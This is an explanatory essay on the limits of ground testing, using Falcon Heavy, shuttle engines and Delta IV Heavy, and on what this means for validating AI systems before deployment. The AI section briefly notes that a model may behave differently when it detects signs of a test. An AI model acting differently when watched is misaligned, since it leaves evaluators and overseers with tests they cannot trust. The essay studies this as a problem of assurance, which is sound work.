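# Falcon Heavy, the limits of ground testing, and the validation of AI before deployment

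## What a test before use can and cannot show

In July 2017, SpaceX founder Elon Musk told a conference in Washington that much about the company's new Falcon Heavy rocket was "really impossible to test on the ground", according to Spaceflight Now's *Musk sets expectations low for maiden Falcon Heavy launch*. SpaceX could test the rocket's three boosters one at a time, but the first full test of all three together would be the rocket's first flight.

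Most engineers have to judge whether a machine will work before anyone depends on it, using evidence from something other than real use, such as a test stand, a vacuum chamber, a simulator or a set of sample questions. Developers of AI systems face this problem when they decide whether to deploy a system, which means putting it into real use where its actions have real effects. They cannot reproduce in advance everything that millions of people will ask of it. The published argument over rockets and AI mostly concerns Starship, a later SpaceX vehicle, but Falcon Heavy is a simpler example of the testing problem.

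### Verification, validation and the ladder of tests

The NASA Systems Engineering Handbook distinguishes verification from validation. Verification checks whether a product meets its written specification, while validation checks whether it does what people need in real use. An engine that delivers the specified thrust passes verification even if that thrust is too low to lift the payload.

White and Tilney (2016) wrote the *Test Like You Fly Process Guide for Space, Launch, and Ground Systems* for the Aerospace Corporation, a nonprofit that advises the US government on space programmes. They cite a number of missions that met every requirement on the ground and then failed early in flight, and they note that specifications seldom include the most basic requirement, that the system shall work. Aviation has a similar record. In *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2024),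 who have long worked on the safety of critical software, write that no accident of a modern aircraft has come from a failure of verification. They trace the failures to the requirements. Before the fatal Boeing 737 crashes, for instance, nobody had properly dealt with the chance that one faulty sensor would feed false readings to the flight-control software.

Tests before use come in levels, as the history of the space shuttle's main engines shows. Gill, Gurecki and colleagues recount that history from inside NASA in *The Test Like You Fly and Test What You Fly Approach*. The lowest level is the component test, which covers one part alone. Engineers ran 575 single-engine firings before the first shuttle flight in 1981. The software equivalent is to give one program module chosen inputs and compare its outputs with the right answers.

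A subsystem test checks several parts working together. For the shuttle, engineers mounted three engines in a flight-weight tail section, fed them from a flight-like tank and ran 18 tests. The tests exposed at least four significant failures, any of which might have destroyed the first shuttle or killed its crew. For software, a comparable test runs a complete flight computer in a laboratory, with a simulator in place of the equipment that will send it data.

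An integrated test runs the whole assembled system. NASA did this for the shuttle with a static fire, in which the engines run while the rocket is held down on the pad. It carried out seven over the programme's 30 years. Integrated tests can also reveal software faults. Before launching the International Space Station's American laboratory module, engineers powered up the entire module and ran its laptops, robotics workstation and data links together. The main command computers crashed because the software laboratory had simulated the data traffic inaccurately, and under the real load the processors could not finish their tasks in time. Engineers reworked the software before launch.

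The highest level of testing is a trial in real conditions, such as a launch or running the same computers in orbit. Aircraft testers divide this trial into many small steps. *The Right Stuff for AI*, a comparison of flight testing and AI by the former flight-test engineer O'Connor, describes a typical first flight as a takeoff, a brief loop around the airfield and a landing. Testers then work outward towards the limits of the design. Software companies can do something similar with a staged release, giving a new version to a few users first and widening access as evidence comes in. An orbital rocket allows much less of this, because once it leaves the pad it has to go through the whole ascent.

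### Why parts that pass alone can fail together

Among *n* parts there are *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs. A single Falcon 9 booster has nine engines and therefore 36 pairs, while Falcon Heavy has 27 engines and 351 pairs, almost ten times as many. Firing each booster alone tests 3 × 36 = 108 of those pairs. The other 243 link engines on different boosters and can be tested only when all three boosters fire together. The 27 engines also form 2,925 groups of three, and more than 134 million groups of two or more.

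Most of those groups are harmless, and engineers can rule out many with ordinary physics. But there are still too many for any test schedule to cover, so engineers have to choose which interactions to examine based on what they already understand.

Parts affect one another most physically through loads. Manufacturers shake, heat or strain a part beyond what they expect it to meet in use, and the level it survives is its qualification level. But the loads it meets depend on the parts around it. Adding engines increases the vibration where a part is mounted, even though the part itself has not changed. Musk said Falcon Heavy's added engines pushed much of its hardware past its qualification levels. NASA therefore warns its engineers against relying on a reused part's record in its original application. Parts also share resources such as electrical power, memory or, in the station's computers,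 processor time, and a shortage may appear only when everything runs at once.

Timing faults are harder to detect. White and Tilney's best example is NASA's Wide-field Infrared Explorer, a small space telescope that failed just after its launch in March 1999. A chip in the box that fired the satellite's explosive charges behaved unpredictably for a few milliseconds when it came on after hours without power. In orbit, that was long enough to fire the charges that released the telescope's cover. The frozen hydrogen that cooled the instrument vented into space, and the satellite tumbled.

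The tests had missed this fault for three specific reasons. On the bench, engineers used a power supply whose voltage rose too slowly to trigger it. In the system test, they used a simulator that ignored the first 23 milliseconds to protect some relay contacts, but the fault was over within 14. They had also switched the box on and off many times without leaving it off long enough for the fault to appear.

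Tests can also miss wrong assumptions at interfaces, the points where one part hands something to another. NASA lost Mars Climate Orbiter because a planning tool on the ground worked in English units while the spacecraft needed commands based on metric ones. Each side could pass a test that assumed its own units. More careful specifications would have caught that mistake, but White and Tilney doubt that specifications can catch everything. They argue that nobody can fully specify an interface in a modern space system across enough combinations of conditions.

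Evidence for testing the whole chain comes from a review of 50 end-to-end tests on 23 spacecraft, which the projects ran after they had finished checking requirements. On average, each test exposed three or four flaws serious enough to impair the spacecraft's main mission. In a separate US Air Force case, a 72-hour rehearsal failed in its 68th hour because of software defects that every earlier test had missed. A two-day rehearsal might well have passed. These findings don't show how many flaws the end-to-end tests missed, but they make it hard to believe that a system will work just because each component passed its own tests.

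### When the integrated test is missing

If integrated tests find so much, a missing one needs an explanation, and the explanations differ in what anyone can do about them.

Sometimes no test facility is big enough for the whole system. SpaceX's Texas site had no stand that could fire all 27 of Falcon Heavy's engines at once, so they first fired together on the launch pad, Spaceflight Now reported. NASA has a broader form of this problem with Artemis, its programme to return astronauts to the Moon, because the vehicles are built and launched separately and first meet in space. Money and early planning can often solve the problem. The space station programme originally planned to ship its modules straight to launch, but it changed the plan and tested them together on the ground, according to Gill and colleagues.

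Money helps less where engineers cannot reproduce the conditions of flight. No test stand reproduces weightlessness or the airflow over a rocket as it passes the speed of sound. Firing a fuelled rocket stage on a stand is established practice, but White and Tilney think it is probably infeasible to do this inside a chamber whose temperature and pressure change as they would during ascent. Engineers use approximations instead, some of them rough. A standard acoustic test exposes a spacecraft to constant noise for 60 seconds, while a real ascent can last up to an hour, with noise that varies throughout. A vacuum chamber may take eight hours to reach a pressure that a rocket reaches in minutes.

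A realistic test can cause the accident that people fear. Learning how a fully fuelled rocket behaves at full thrust requires firing one. Even the preparations are risky. In September 2016 a Falcon 9 exploded on its Florida pad during fuelling for a static fire and badly damaged the launch complex. Better facilities do not remove this problem, but containment makes the test tolerable. Containment means keeping the effects of a failure away from people who did not agree to the risk, for example by clearing the area and routing the flight over the ocean.

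All of these differ from a case where engineers could have run a test and chose not to. During the development of Mars Polar Lander, a realistic test found a hardware problem. Engineers changed the design but decided against repeating the test, although they had already run it once and could have done so again. The first problem had masked another, in the logic that shut off the descent engines, and the lander crashed on Mars. The remedy for a loss like that is better decisions about testing. When nobody can test an interaction beforehand, the team must instead decide how much to risk on the first real trial.

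### "Test like you fly"

Spaceflight engineers have a rule, "test like you fly", which means that tests before launch should resemble the mission as closely as possible in equipment, software, sequence, timing and people. The rule is obvious, but nobody can follow it completely. White and Tilney turned it into a procedure, and the more useful half of that procedure deals with cases where engineers cannot follow the rule.

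The team starts with the mission's timeline, supposes that the mission has failed, and works backwards to everything that might have caused the failure. It then derives candidate tests and asks of each whether physics allows it, whether the equipment exists, whether it would be sensitive to the flaw in question, and whether the answer is worth the cost. The infrared telescope's tests were not sensitive enough. White (2008), in *“Test Like You Fly” Philosophy Applied to Ground Segment Testing*, had earlier presented the idea as a grid. The rows are stages of a flight, the columns are conditions such as environment, configuration and timing, and each cell records whether engineers can, should or cannot test that combination.

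For every test they do run, engineers then list the exceptions, which are the ways the test differs from the mission. They ask what flaws each difference could hide, how bad the worst of them would be, and whether a flaw might appear only in combination with some other missing condition. They can drop an exception that has no credible link to a serious failure. If there is a link, they must rule out the flaw by other means or report it to the programme's managers as a known risk. Gill and colleagues propose that Artemis go further by scoring each exception and keeping them all in one searchable database. They propose this because NASA has no agency-wide standard for the rule, and because programmes often write down and accept the gaps at the end, when little time or money remains to close them.

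When a test is missing, the weak point is whatever replaces it. *Evaluation and Test Requirements for Liquid Rocket Engines* (Murphy, Thomas and colleagues, 2023), a standard prepared for the US Space Force, requires "integrated testing or relevant analysis" of how clustered engines affect one another, so calculation may replace a firing. Yet The Aerospace Corporation's *Design Assurance* guidance treats a critical fault ruled out by analysis alone as a continuing risk to the programme, because analysis covers only the factors known at the time and omits unknown interactions. A list of exceptions has the same limit, since it includes only the differences that somebody noticed, but it does let the people who approve a launch see which of their beliefs rest on calculation.

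### Systems without separate parts

Rocket testing starts with parts that each have a specification. A learned system cannot be divided into parts like these, because it is software whose behaviour comes from training on data instead of from rules that people wrote. Developers start with a network of adjustable numbers, many billions of them in a large language model. A training procedure gradually adjusts these numbers to improve the network's outputs, without anyone deciding what any single number is for.

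An engineer can find the routine that holds altitude in a hand-coded autopilot, read what it should do and test it alone. No one can isolate the part of a language model that gives medical advice and test it the same way. Researchers do find structure inside trained networks, but they have no written specification to test it against.

AI developers therefore mostly can't test part by part. They can separately test the ordinary code around a model, such as filters and user interfaces, but they have to test the model itself as a whole. Pre-deployment evaluations, the tests that come before anyone outside the developer can use a system, all test the same set of numbers with different questions, although covering chemistry in one session and programming in the next can look like testing separate parts. Further training aimed at one behaviour can also shift others.

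Bloomfield and Rushby identify where AI makes the usual process for critical systems difficult. In that process, engineers describe the environment, state what the system must do, identify hazards, write safety requirements and check that these cover the hazards. They then specify how the system will work, verify that it works that way, and assemble the evidence into an overall argument for safety. Learned systems are difficult to specify and verify because engineers lack strong knowledge of how the software operates in any particular instance. General-purpose models make the earlier steps difficult too, because the developer does not know where customers will use the model. Not knowing this is a serious gap if, as Bloomfield and Rushby insist, safety is a property of a whole system in its surroundings. They note that the US aviation regulator certifies aircraft, engines and propellers, but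 never software by itself.

One proposed remedy is a guard, a separate, verifiable component that checks the system's behaviour as it runs. Guards work well where someone can define the safe region, as with pressure and temperature in a nuclear plant. Defining it for open-ended conversation is much harder.

Learned systems are easier than rockets to test whole. They need no test stand, and developers can easily copy and run the complete model, so they can put millions of questions to it before release. But developers cannot reproduce in advance all the ways people will use it. People will bring requests, documents and connected tools that differ systematically from the test material, a mismatch that researchers call distribution shift. A model may also behave differently when it detects signs of a test. O'Connor expects the safe operating range of an AI system to have more dimensions than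 an aircraft's, and to move if the system keeps learning. O'Connor leaves open whether that difficulty comes from AI itself, from poor instruments, or merely from a lack of the decades of experience that aviation has had.

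## Falcon Heavy, 2017 to 2026

Musk made his remark about ground testing on 19 July 2017, in a lunchtime conversation with Kirk Shireman, manager of the International Space Station programme, according to ISS National Lab's *SpaceX Founder Elon Musk Gives Lively and Insightful Discussion on Innovation* (2017). Falcon Heavy was about four years late by then, and Musk was explaining why it was so much harder than SpaceX had expected.

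Musk said that "so much" was impossible to test, not everything, and in the same conversation he used the milder phrase "really difficult to test on the ground". He said SpaceX could fire the engines before launch and could try to simulate the effect of having 27 of them and the airflow near the speed of sound.

Musk gave a loose forecast, with no number attached. He saw "a real good chance" that the rocket would not reach orbit, and he would count it as a win if it got far enough from the launch pad to leave the pad undamaged. Inverse (2017) reports that he summed up the launch as "major pucker factor", which is military slang for fear. He was talking about this one rocket, not about testing in general. In the remarks quoted by Spaceflight Now and by Gebhardt, in *Falcon Heavy prepares for debut flight as Musk urges caution on expectations*, he worried only about the ascent and did not mention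 the centre booster's return to Earth, which is what went wrong.

### Why three boosters are harder than one

SpaceX had first thought it could strap two Falcon 9 boosters to the sides of a third. Musk told the conference that the company had been "pretty naive" about this and named six things that change when the side boosters are added.

Falcon Heavy's engines take a moment to build up thrust when they start. If the engines on one side of the rocket build thrust before those on the other, the uneven push twists the structure. Gebhardt reports that this twisting could have wrecked the frames that hold the nine engines at the base of each booster.

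Noise and vibration also grow. Rocket exhaust mixes violently with the surrounding air and produces sound strong enough to shake hardware loose. Musk said Falcon Heavy tripled the vibration and acoustics. If that means three times the sound power, the increase is 10 × log₁₀ 3, or almost 5 decibels. A part that SpaceX had qualified for Falcon 9 with less margin than that would have none left on Falcon Heavy.

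A rocket experiences transonic buffet near the speed of sound. Air speeds up as it flows around a nose cone or a bulge, so it becomes supersonic there before the rocket does. Each pocket of supersonic air ends in a shock wave, a thin layer across which the pressure jumps. These shocks move back and forth, shaking the rocket's skin underneath. With three boosters side by side, a shock from one can strike its neighbour, or two shocks can meet and strengthen each other.

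Soon afterwards comes the moment of greatest aerodynamic pressure, which engineers call Max-Q. The pressure is

q = ½ρv²,

where ρ is the density of the air and v is the rocket's speed. Speed rises during the ascent while the air thins out, so q climbs to a peak and then falls. The peak is most dangerous in a strong crosswind, because the rocket then meets the air at an angle and the pressure bends it. Three joined boosters have a different shape from one, so they bend differently under the same wind.

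The centre booster, or core, carries loads that no Falcon 9 does. Each side booster supplies a third of the thrust at lift-off but carries no upper stage or payload, so it passes its spare thrust to the core through the attachments. Musk later put the combined load from the two sides at over a million pounds, roughly the weight of 450 tonnes.

Finally, Falcon Heavy has to release its two side boosters about two and a half minutes into the flight, while the core is still firing between them. A Falcon 9 has only one booster to drop, and it drops it from behind. If one of Falcon Heavy's side boosters released late or swung inwards, it could destroy the rocket.

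By February 2018 Musk had added to the list. He said it was not clear which risk was the highest, but SpaceNews reported that he was thinking about how the three boosters would affect one another, including unforeseen resonances. A resonance occurs when something pushes a structure at a rate at which it naturally sways, so that each push adds to the motion. Three long tubes joined together can sway in ways that a single tube cannot, for example with the outer two moving against the middle one. *From Shaking to 'Cannonballing' Ice*, an article published on launch day, also lists Musk's fear that ice might fall from the upper stage and punch through a side booster's nose cone.

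### What SpaceX tested on the ground

Both side boosters on the first Falcon Heavy had already flown once as the first stage of a Falcon 9, one carrying cargo to the space station and the other a communications satellite. SpaceX then fired each of the three boosters alone in Texas for the full length of a flight burn, according to Spaceflight101's *Momentous Static Fire Test Moves SpaceX Falcon Heavy Closer to Maiden Launch* (2018). These tests provided a lot of information about the engines but almost none about the effects of joining the boosters.

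SpaceX relied first on design to deal with those effects. It gave the core a new airframe and a much stronger structure at the base to take the load from the side boosters. Some changes forced others that were hard to predict. A side booster needs a nose cone where a Falcon 9 booster has an open cylinder, which helps the booster steer by deflecting air as it descends. Without the cylinder, the steering fins lose much of their effect, so SpaceX redesigned the fins and the control system too. Musk described all this at the press conference after the flight. He guessed that the company had spent over half a billion dollars and said it had tried to cancel the programme three times, according to an unofficial transcript, *Falcon Heavy Demo Post-Launch Presser* (theinternetftw, 2018).

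The finished structure had a margin of 40% above the loads expected in flight, compared with 25% on other rockets. A larger margin is a sensible way to deal with loads nobody has measured, but engineers calculate it from a prediction. A real load 50% above the prediction would have exceeded the margin.

The uneven start was easier to fix. The space shuttle had lit its three engines 120 milliseconds apart, and SpaceX took a similar approach with Falcon Heavy. Its 27 engines light two at a time, in such quick succession that they appear to light together.

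SpaceX first put the assembled rocket on its Florida pad on 28 December 2017, to check that everything fitted. It then filled the rocket with propellant at least three times in January without lighting the engines. NASASpaceflight (2018) attributes most of the delays in this period to pad equipment that SpaceX had rebuilt for the wider rocket, such as the clamps and the masts that carry fuel lines. On 24 January the company static-fired all 27 engines. It had planned a 12-second burn, compared with the usual three to seven seconds for a Falcon 9. Spaceflight101 thought the firing looked a little shorter than planned, but Musk declared it good.

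This static fire showed that the staggered start worked and that the pad could fuel and control three boosters at once. It also gave SpaceX its first structural measurements from the complete rocket to compare with its computer models. But the test lasted only 12 seconds, less than a tenth of the time the side boosters burn in flight, and a rocket in clamps vibrates differently from one that is free to move. The rocket was also standing still, so the test provided no data on airflow.

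| Risk | Evidence before launch | What remained for the flight |
|---|---|---|
| Starting 27 engines together | Static fire of the whole rocket | Running them together for a full ascent |
| Noise and vibration | Static fire, for conditions on the pad | Vibration of an unclamped rocket |
| Load on the core | New airframe, structural data from the static fire | The full load under acceleration |
| Transonic buffet and Max-Q | Simulation | Real air flowing around three boosters |
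| Separation of the side boosters | Ground tests of the release system | Release at speed, beside a firing core |

The static fire was best at testing a risk that SpaceX could create on the pad. Before the flight, SpaceX had assessed the aerodynamic risks on Musk's list almost entirely by calculation.

### The flight of 6 February 2018

SpaceX arranged the first launch so that losing the rocket would do limited harm. The rocket carried no crew or customer's satellite, only Musk's Tesla, and it flew out over the Atlantic. The main risk was to the pad, which Musk told reporters the day before might take most of a year to rebuild. SpaceX had its other Florida pad back in service by then, so it could have kept flying Falcon 9. NASA had more reason to worry, because SpaceX was going to launch astronauts from the Falcon Heavy pad.

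According to The Space Review's *Falcon Heavy finally takes flight*, controllers delayed the launch by more than two hours because high winds would have put loads on the rocket about 20% above its limits. It lifted off at 3:45 in the afternoon, with 15 minutes left in the launch window. All 27 engines lit, and the rocket passed through the speed of sound and Max-Q without shaking apart. The side boosters separated cleanly and landed back at Cape Canaveral within moments of each other. The upper stage reached orbit with almost exactly as much propellant left as SpaceX had predicted.

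The upper stage then coasted for six hours through the Van Allen belts, zones of intense radiation around the Earth, before firing again to send the car into orbit around the Sun. SpaceX included the coast to show that the upper stage could still restart after hours of cold and radiation, as it must to carry US Air Force satellites all the way to a high orbit.

The core had to relight three engines to slow down for its landing on a ship, but only the middle one lit. The core was lost when it hit the sea at about 480 kilometres an hour, 100 metres from the ship, damaging two of the ship's thrusters. Merlin engines light with a fluid that burns on contact with oxygen, and each restart in flight needs a fresh dose. Musk explained the following week that too little fluid remained for the outer two engines after several earlier relights, and he called the fix "pretty obvious", according to the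 Los Angeles Times' *SpaceX's Falcon Heavy center booster lacked enough ignition fluid to light engines*.

None of the failures Musk had publicly feared happened, but SpaceX lost the core because it ran short of ignition fluid. A shortage like this doesn't depend on shock waves or resonance, so people can in principle find it without flying, by adding up the restarts and the fluid each one uses. But Musk did not explain how this shortage came about, so nobody outside the company can say whether a better calculation or a longer ground test would have exposed it.

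### What one success says about the forecast

The rocket reached orbit, but one flight can't settle whether Musk was wrong about the "real good chance" that it wouldn't. Suppose an engineer had thought the chance of failure was equally likely to be 50% or 10%. After one success, the probability that the higher figure is right falls only from 50% to 36%, so the engineer could still reasonably hold either view.

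The forecast also had a public purpose. Musk said that he wanted "to set expectations accordingly", and a company that predicts failure looks good if it succeeds. He also made the forecast six months before the static fire, so the odds may have improved by launch day. But he seems to have meant it, since he said after the flight, "I really didn't think this would work".

Falcon Heavy's later successes are less relevant than they look to whether the doubts in 2017 were reasonable. Much of the uncertainty then was about whether the design contained a serious flaw. If it did, the first flight would probably fail, and if it didn't, most flights would succeed. Someone could reasonably have given even odds on such a flaw, and a long run of successes afterwards would show only that the flaw was not there.

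Musk reasoned similarly. On the eve of the launch, he told reporters that rockets fail either because the design is flawed or because someone built or launched a good design inconsistently. He said a single successful flight rules out a design flaw. He was partly right. One success rules out the grossest errors, such as a flaw that would shake the rocket to pieces at Max-Q on every flight, and those errors are a large part of the danger for a new rocket.

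But "eliminates" is too strong. The flight showed that the design worked in that day's winds with one car on board, though the rocket can lift up to 64 tonnes to low orbit. A weakness that appears only with a heavy payload or a different flight path would have stayed hidden. SpaceX also built the next Falcon Heavy to a newer version of the Falcon 9 design. And although the first flight reached its planned orbit, the core's shortage of ignition fluid might count as a design flaw.

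Engineers have a standard formula for how much a run of successes proves. Suppose every launch succeeds with the same probability R, independently of the others. The chance of n successes in a row is then Rⁿ. If Rⁿ is small, a perfect record would be surprising unless the rocket were more reliable than R. Statisticians therefore say that n successes without a failure show a reliability of at least R with confidence

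C = 1 − Rⁿ.

Solving the formula for R gives R = (1 − C)^(1/n), the reliability that the record supports at confidence C, which engineers call the demonstrated reliability. For a single success, it is 50% at 50% confidence and 5% at 95% confidence. Statistically, then, one successful flight rules out only a rocket that nearly always fails. Anyone who trusted Falcon Heavy more than that in February 2018 was relying on engineering knowledge as well as the flight.

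The FAA licenses commercial launches in the United States. Its guide to estimating a rocket's probability of failure treats designs with fewer than two completed flights separately from those with more.

### How flights and reviews can replace each other

Falcon Heavy's most demanding customers launch satellites that cost far more than the rocket. In *Military Certification the Next Big Test for SpaceX's Falcon Heavy*, space consultant Charles Miller told Erwin (2018) that the owner of a satellite costing half a billion dollars or more hardly cares whether the launch costs $90 million or $140 million, because reliability matters much more. But a government that waits for a long flight record before using a new rocket may wait many years and give up the benefit of competition in the meantime.

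In 2011, the US Air Force, NASA and the National Reconnaissance Office (NRO), which runs America's spy satellites, agreed on a common approach in *Coordinated Strategy Among the United States Air Force, the National Reconnaissance Office*. It sorts payloads into four classes, from A for the most valuable to D for those whose owners can accept a high risk, and rockets into three risk categories. A class A payload must go on a rocket in the lowest-risk category, but a class D payload can go on a rocket's first flight, which gives a new company a way to start.

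A company can reach that category in any of four ways. The fewer flights it has flown, the more of its engineering work it has to show the government. The table also shows the reliability that each number of flights demonstrates if none of them fail.

| Successful flights required | Shown at 50% confidence | Shown at 95% confidence | Main government review |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 in a row | 95% | 81% | Flight margins, calculated reliability and range safety, but no audit of manufacturing |
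| 6, at least 3 in a row | 89% | 61% | Also audits of manufacturing and quality, a design review and independent analysis |
| 3, at least 2 in a row | 79% | 37% | Also detailed test results, review boards for each subsystem and a study of how the whole vehicle might fail |
| 2 in a row | 71% | 22% | Acceptance of each major design review from the first requirements on, verified test results and a physical audit of the hardware |

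NASA's certification matrix offers three routes to low-risk certification, requiring 14, six or three successful flights. The two shorter routes are open only to a rocket that has evolved from an existing family, and only if its maker already has a rocket certified as low-risk. Falcon Heavy is a natural candidate because it evolved from Falcon 9, but the family record is better evidence for some parts than for others. Hundreds of engine firings on Falcon 9 are strong evidence about a Merlin engine on Falcon Heavy, but much weaker evidence about shock waves between boosters, because Falcon 9 has only one booster.

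Under the matrix, a rocket can also keep its certification after a failure if a NASA review board agrees with the maker about the cause and the correction. That is reasonable, since a well-understood failure can leave a rocket safer, but it shows how much NASA's trust depends on explaining failures as well as counting flights.

A flight tests every part together under real conditions, so it can reveal a fault that nobody has thought of, but only if that day's conditions trigger it. Reviewers can consider rare winds, worn parts and heavy payloads that no flight has yet encountered, though they can only check for faults they can imagine. The 2011 strategy treats a dozen flights and a deep review as equivalent, but it includes no calculation to support this, and one would be hard to produce.

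The Air Force certifies rockets for its most valuable payloads at a design reliability of 98%, according to the U.S. Department of Defense Inspector General's *Evaluation of the Air Force's Certification of Space Launch Vehicles* (2020). Engineers calculate design reliability from what they know of the parts and how they might fail. Demonstrating 98% reliability by flying would take 35 straight successes at 50% confidence, or 149 at 95%. Two successful flights demonstrate only 71% at 50% confidence, so on the shortest route to certification, nearly all of the remaining assurance has to come from analysis.

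### Certified after one flight

The Air Force had certified Falcon 9 in 2015, after 18 flights and a two-year process that Air Force Magazine's *What's Next for SpaceX's Falcon Heavy?* (2018) calls "sometimes bumpy". It certified Falcon Heavy much faster, on 19 June 2018, a little over four months after the rocket's first flight, and two days later announced a $130 million contract with SpaceX to launch a classified satellite, the Los Angeles Times (2018) reported.

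Even the shortest route under the Air Force's own rule requires two flights, but the Air Force divided its approval of Falcon Heavy into steps. Spaceflight Now's *U.S. Air Force certifies Falcon Heavy rocket, awards launch contract* (2018) reports that SpaceX and the Air Force agreed on a different strategy from the one for Falcon 9, to make the rocket available sooner. One successful flight would let SpaceX win a contract, but the rocket would need three before it carried a national security payload.

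Lieutenant General John Thompson, who ran the Air Force's space and missile centre, confirmed this a year later. He told SpaceNews (2019) that he had certified Falcon Heavy "to compete" in 2018, and that it became fully certified only after its third flight, on 25 June 2019. Even full certification covered only two reference orbits, which are set combinations of payload weight and destination. Bidders in the next round of contracts would have to reach nine.

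Other customers supplied the evidence in between. The second flight, in April 2019, carried a commercial satellite for the Saudi-based operator Arabsat. The third carried 24 small satellites for an Air Force programme that accepts more risk than the military does with its navigation or spy satellites. On that mission the upper stage also made an extra burn to show it could reach the orbits the Air Force cared about. Miller had predicted something like this in 2018, when he said the Pentagon could "sit back and watch" while commercial launches produced the data.

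Three successes match the third route in the 2011 strategy, which suggests that the Air Force also asked for the matching reviews, but the public record doesn't confirm this. The inspector general concluded that the Air Force had generally followed its certification guide, and mentioned a joint work plan that listed what each side would deliver. The public version of the report leaves out almost everything else about Falcon Heavy, including which reviews the Air Force did and what they found. Outsiders therefore can't examine the evidence that stood in for the 11 missing flights.

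The inspector general published one concern that applies to any substitution of this kind. If a company hands over its technical data late, the government may not have time to check it independently before launch. The Air Force denied taking this risk with a GPS satellite on a Falcon 9 in 2018, saying it had postponed the launch by seven months, partly to finish the technical work. The inspector general withdrew the recommendation after seeing further documents.

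The Air Force also limited its early certification of Falcon Heavy to missions with new hardware, although both side boosters on the rocket's first flight had flown before. It had no standard for judging used boosters until March 2019.

### Fourteen flights without a failure

The Air Force did not need Falcon Heavy as soon as it expected. Its first national security mission on the rocket flew in November 2022, on the rocket's fourth flight. NASA has since used Falcon Heavy to launch some of its most valuable spacecraft, including the Europa Clipper probe to one of Jupiter's moons in 2024 and the Nancy Grace Roman Space Telescope in 2026. NASA lists both as examples of class A payloads, which it puts only on low-risk rockets. Falcon Heavy had made fewer than 14 flights when it launched each of them, so NASA cannot have relied on the route that depends mainly on flights.

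Falcon Heavy made its fourteenth flight on 1 October 2026, carrying a classified NRO satellite. Spaceflight Now's *Falcon Heavy to fly its first mission for U.S. spy satellite agency* (2026) gives the count, and FOX 35 Orlando's *Falcon Heavy launch shakes Space Coast with sonic booms* (2026) reports that the launch succeeded. All 14 flights have succeeded. If the Air Force had decided in 2018 to require 14 straight successes, it would have waited more than eight years.

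NASA equates 14 consecutive successful flights with "95% demonstrated reliability at 50% confidence". A rocket with a 5% chance of failing on each flight would have about a 49% chance (0.95¹⁴) of completing its first 14 without a failure, so the confidence is about 51%. At 95% confidence, the same record supports a reliability of only about 81%. Demonstrating 95% reliability at 95% confidence requires 59 successes in a row, which would take Falcon Heavy until the 2050s at its average rate since 2018. One failure along the way would raise the number of flights needed to 93.

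The 81% is the lowest reliability that is reasonably consistent with the record when nobody adds any other knowledge. It doesn't mean that Falcon Heavy fails one time in five. A different calculation, which starts by treating every reliability from zero to 100% as equally likely, gives the fifteenth flight a 15/16, or 94%, chance of success. An engineer can justify a higher figure, but only by using knowledge beyond the count, such as the margins and the data from each flight.

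Both calculations treat the 14 launches as repeated trials of the same thing, but the launches differed somewhat. The rocket that flew in 2018 used older versions of the boosters, and payloads and orbits have varied. Boosters also differ in how many times they have flown. On the October 2026 flight, one side booster was on its second mission and the other on its fourth. Because of this variety, the record is better evidence about the next unfamiliar mission than 14 identical flights would be, though weaker evidence about any one version of the rocket.

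The count also depends on how success is defined. For a customer, it means the satellite reaches its orbit, and by that measure the record is perfect. SpaceX has also tried to land the side boosters 24 times and succeeded every time. It has tried to land the core three times and succeeded once, on the second flight. It no longer tries to land the core on every mission, and for the October 2026 launch it built a new one that it planned to discard.

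## Faults that only flight revealed: Delta IV Heavy and Saturn V

Engineers tested Delta IV Heavy and Saturn V thoroughly, but both had faults that only flight revealed. Boeing's Delta IV Heavy, which flew before Falcon Heavy and was also made of three similar boosters joined side by side, launched on 21 December 2004 in a demonstration for the US Air Force. It released its dummy satellite in too low an orbit. The trouble began at a restriction in a pipe, which had done no harm on any earlier Delta IV. Saturn V, the rocket that took astronauts to the Moon, had a worse second flight in 1968, largely because an engine part that had survived on the test stand broke in a vacuum.

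### Delta IV Heavy's early shutdown

Berglund, Marin and Wilkins give Boeing's account of the preparations in *The Next-Generation Heavy-Lift Vehicle*. The rocket reached its pad at Cape Canaveral in December 2003, a year before launch. In February Boeing checked that the electronic boxes on board could communicate and that the launch range's radio signals would not interfere with them. In April it ran the hardware and software through a simulated flight, from lift-off to the manoeuvres after the satellite's release. In November it ran a similar simulation with the software that would fly.

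Boeing also planned two propellant-loading tests and two wet dress rehearsals, in which the launch team fuels the rocket and counts down without lighting the engines. The last rehearsal, on 27 October 2004, included spinning up the pumps as if for ignition. The list doesn't include firing the three main engines together.

Much of the flight went as planned. The three boosters worked together, the side boosters separated, and the second stage restarted after coasting for about five hours. But the side boosters' engines, and later the core's, shut down about six seconds early.

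Each booster had sensors in the pipe that carried liquid oxygen from the tank to the engine. If the sensors read dry, the flight computer would throttle the engine down and shut it off before the oxygen ran out, because a pump that draws in gas can spin too fast and break apart. On this flight, the sensors read dry while the tank still held enough oxygen for the planned burn, according to SpaceRef's *Root Cause Declared for Delta IV Heavy Demo Mission*, a statement from the investigation.

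The oxygen leaving the tank had to pass a filter screen, a bend and a strut. In simplified form, the pressure just inside the pipe is

p = p₀ + ρah − ½ρv²(1 + K),

where p₀ is the pressure of the gas above the liquid, ρ is the liquid's density, h is its depth and v is the speed of the flow. K stands for the losses at the screen, bend and strut. The acceleration a is what an instrument on board would measure, so it equals one g, the ordinary pull of gravity, while the rocket stands on the pad. If p falls below the pressure at which the oxygen boils, bubbles of vapour form in the liquid. Engineers call this cavitation.

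As the tank emptied, h shrank. Delta IV also let the gas pressure drop as the rocket climbed out of the atmosphere. Near the end of the burn, the oxygen began to vaporise at the top of the pipe, and the vapour pocket grew until it reached the sensors about a metre and a half further down. The computer then shut the engine off, as Boeing had programmed it to do.

Every earlier Delta IV had flown with the same restriction. The investigators concluded that only this mission's combination of acceleration, liquid level and flow rate had lowered the pressure enough to cause the fault. All three appear in the formula, so a pipe can be safe at every value of one, with the other two held fixed, and still fail at a different combination. Having three boosters did not help, because all three had the same pipe.

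The pad tests could not have produced that combination. A wet dress rehearsal takes place at one g, and it fills the tank without draining it as fast as a running engine would. A simulated flight can confirm that a dry reading will stop the engine, but it can't confirm that the reading will be correct.

The second stage burned longer than planned to make up for the lost six seconds. It then ran out of oxygen during its third and final burn, before it reached the intended orbit.

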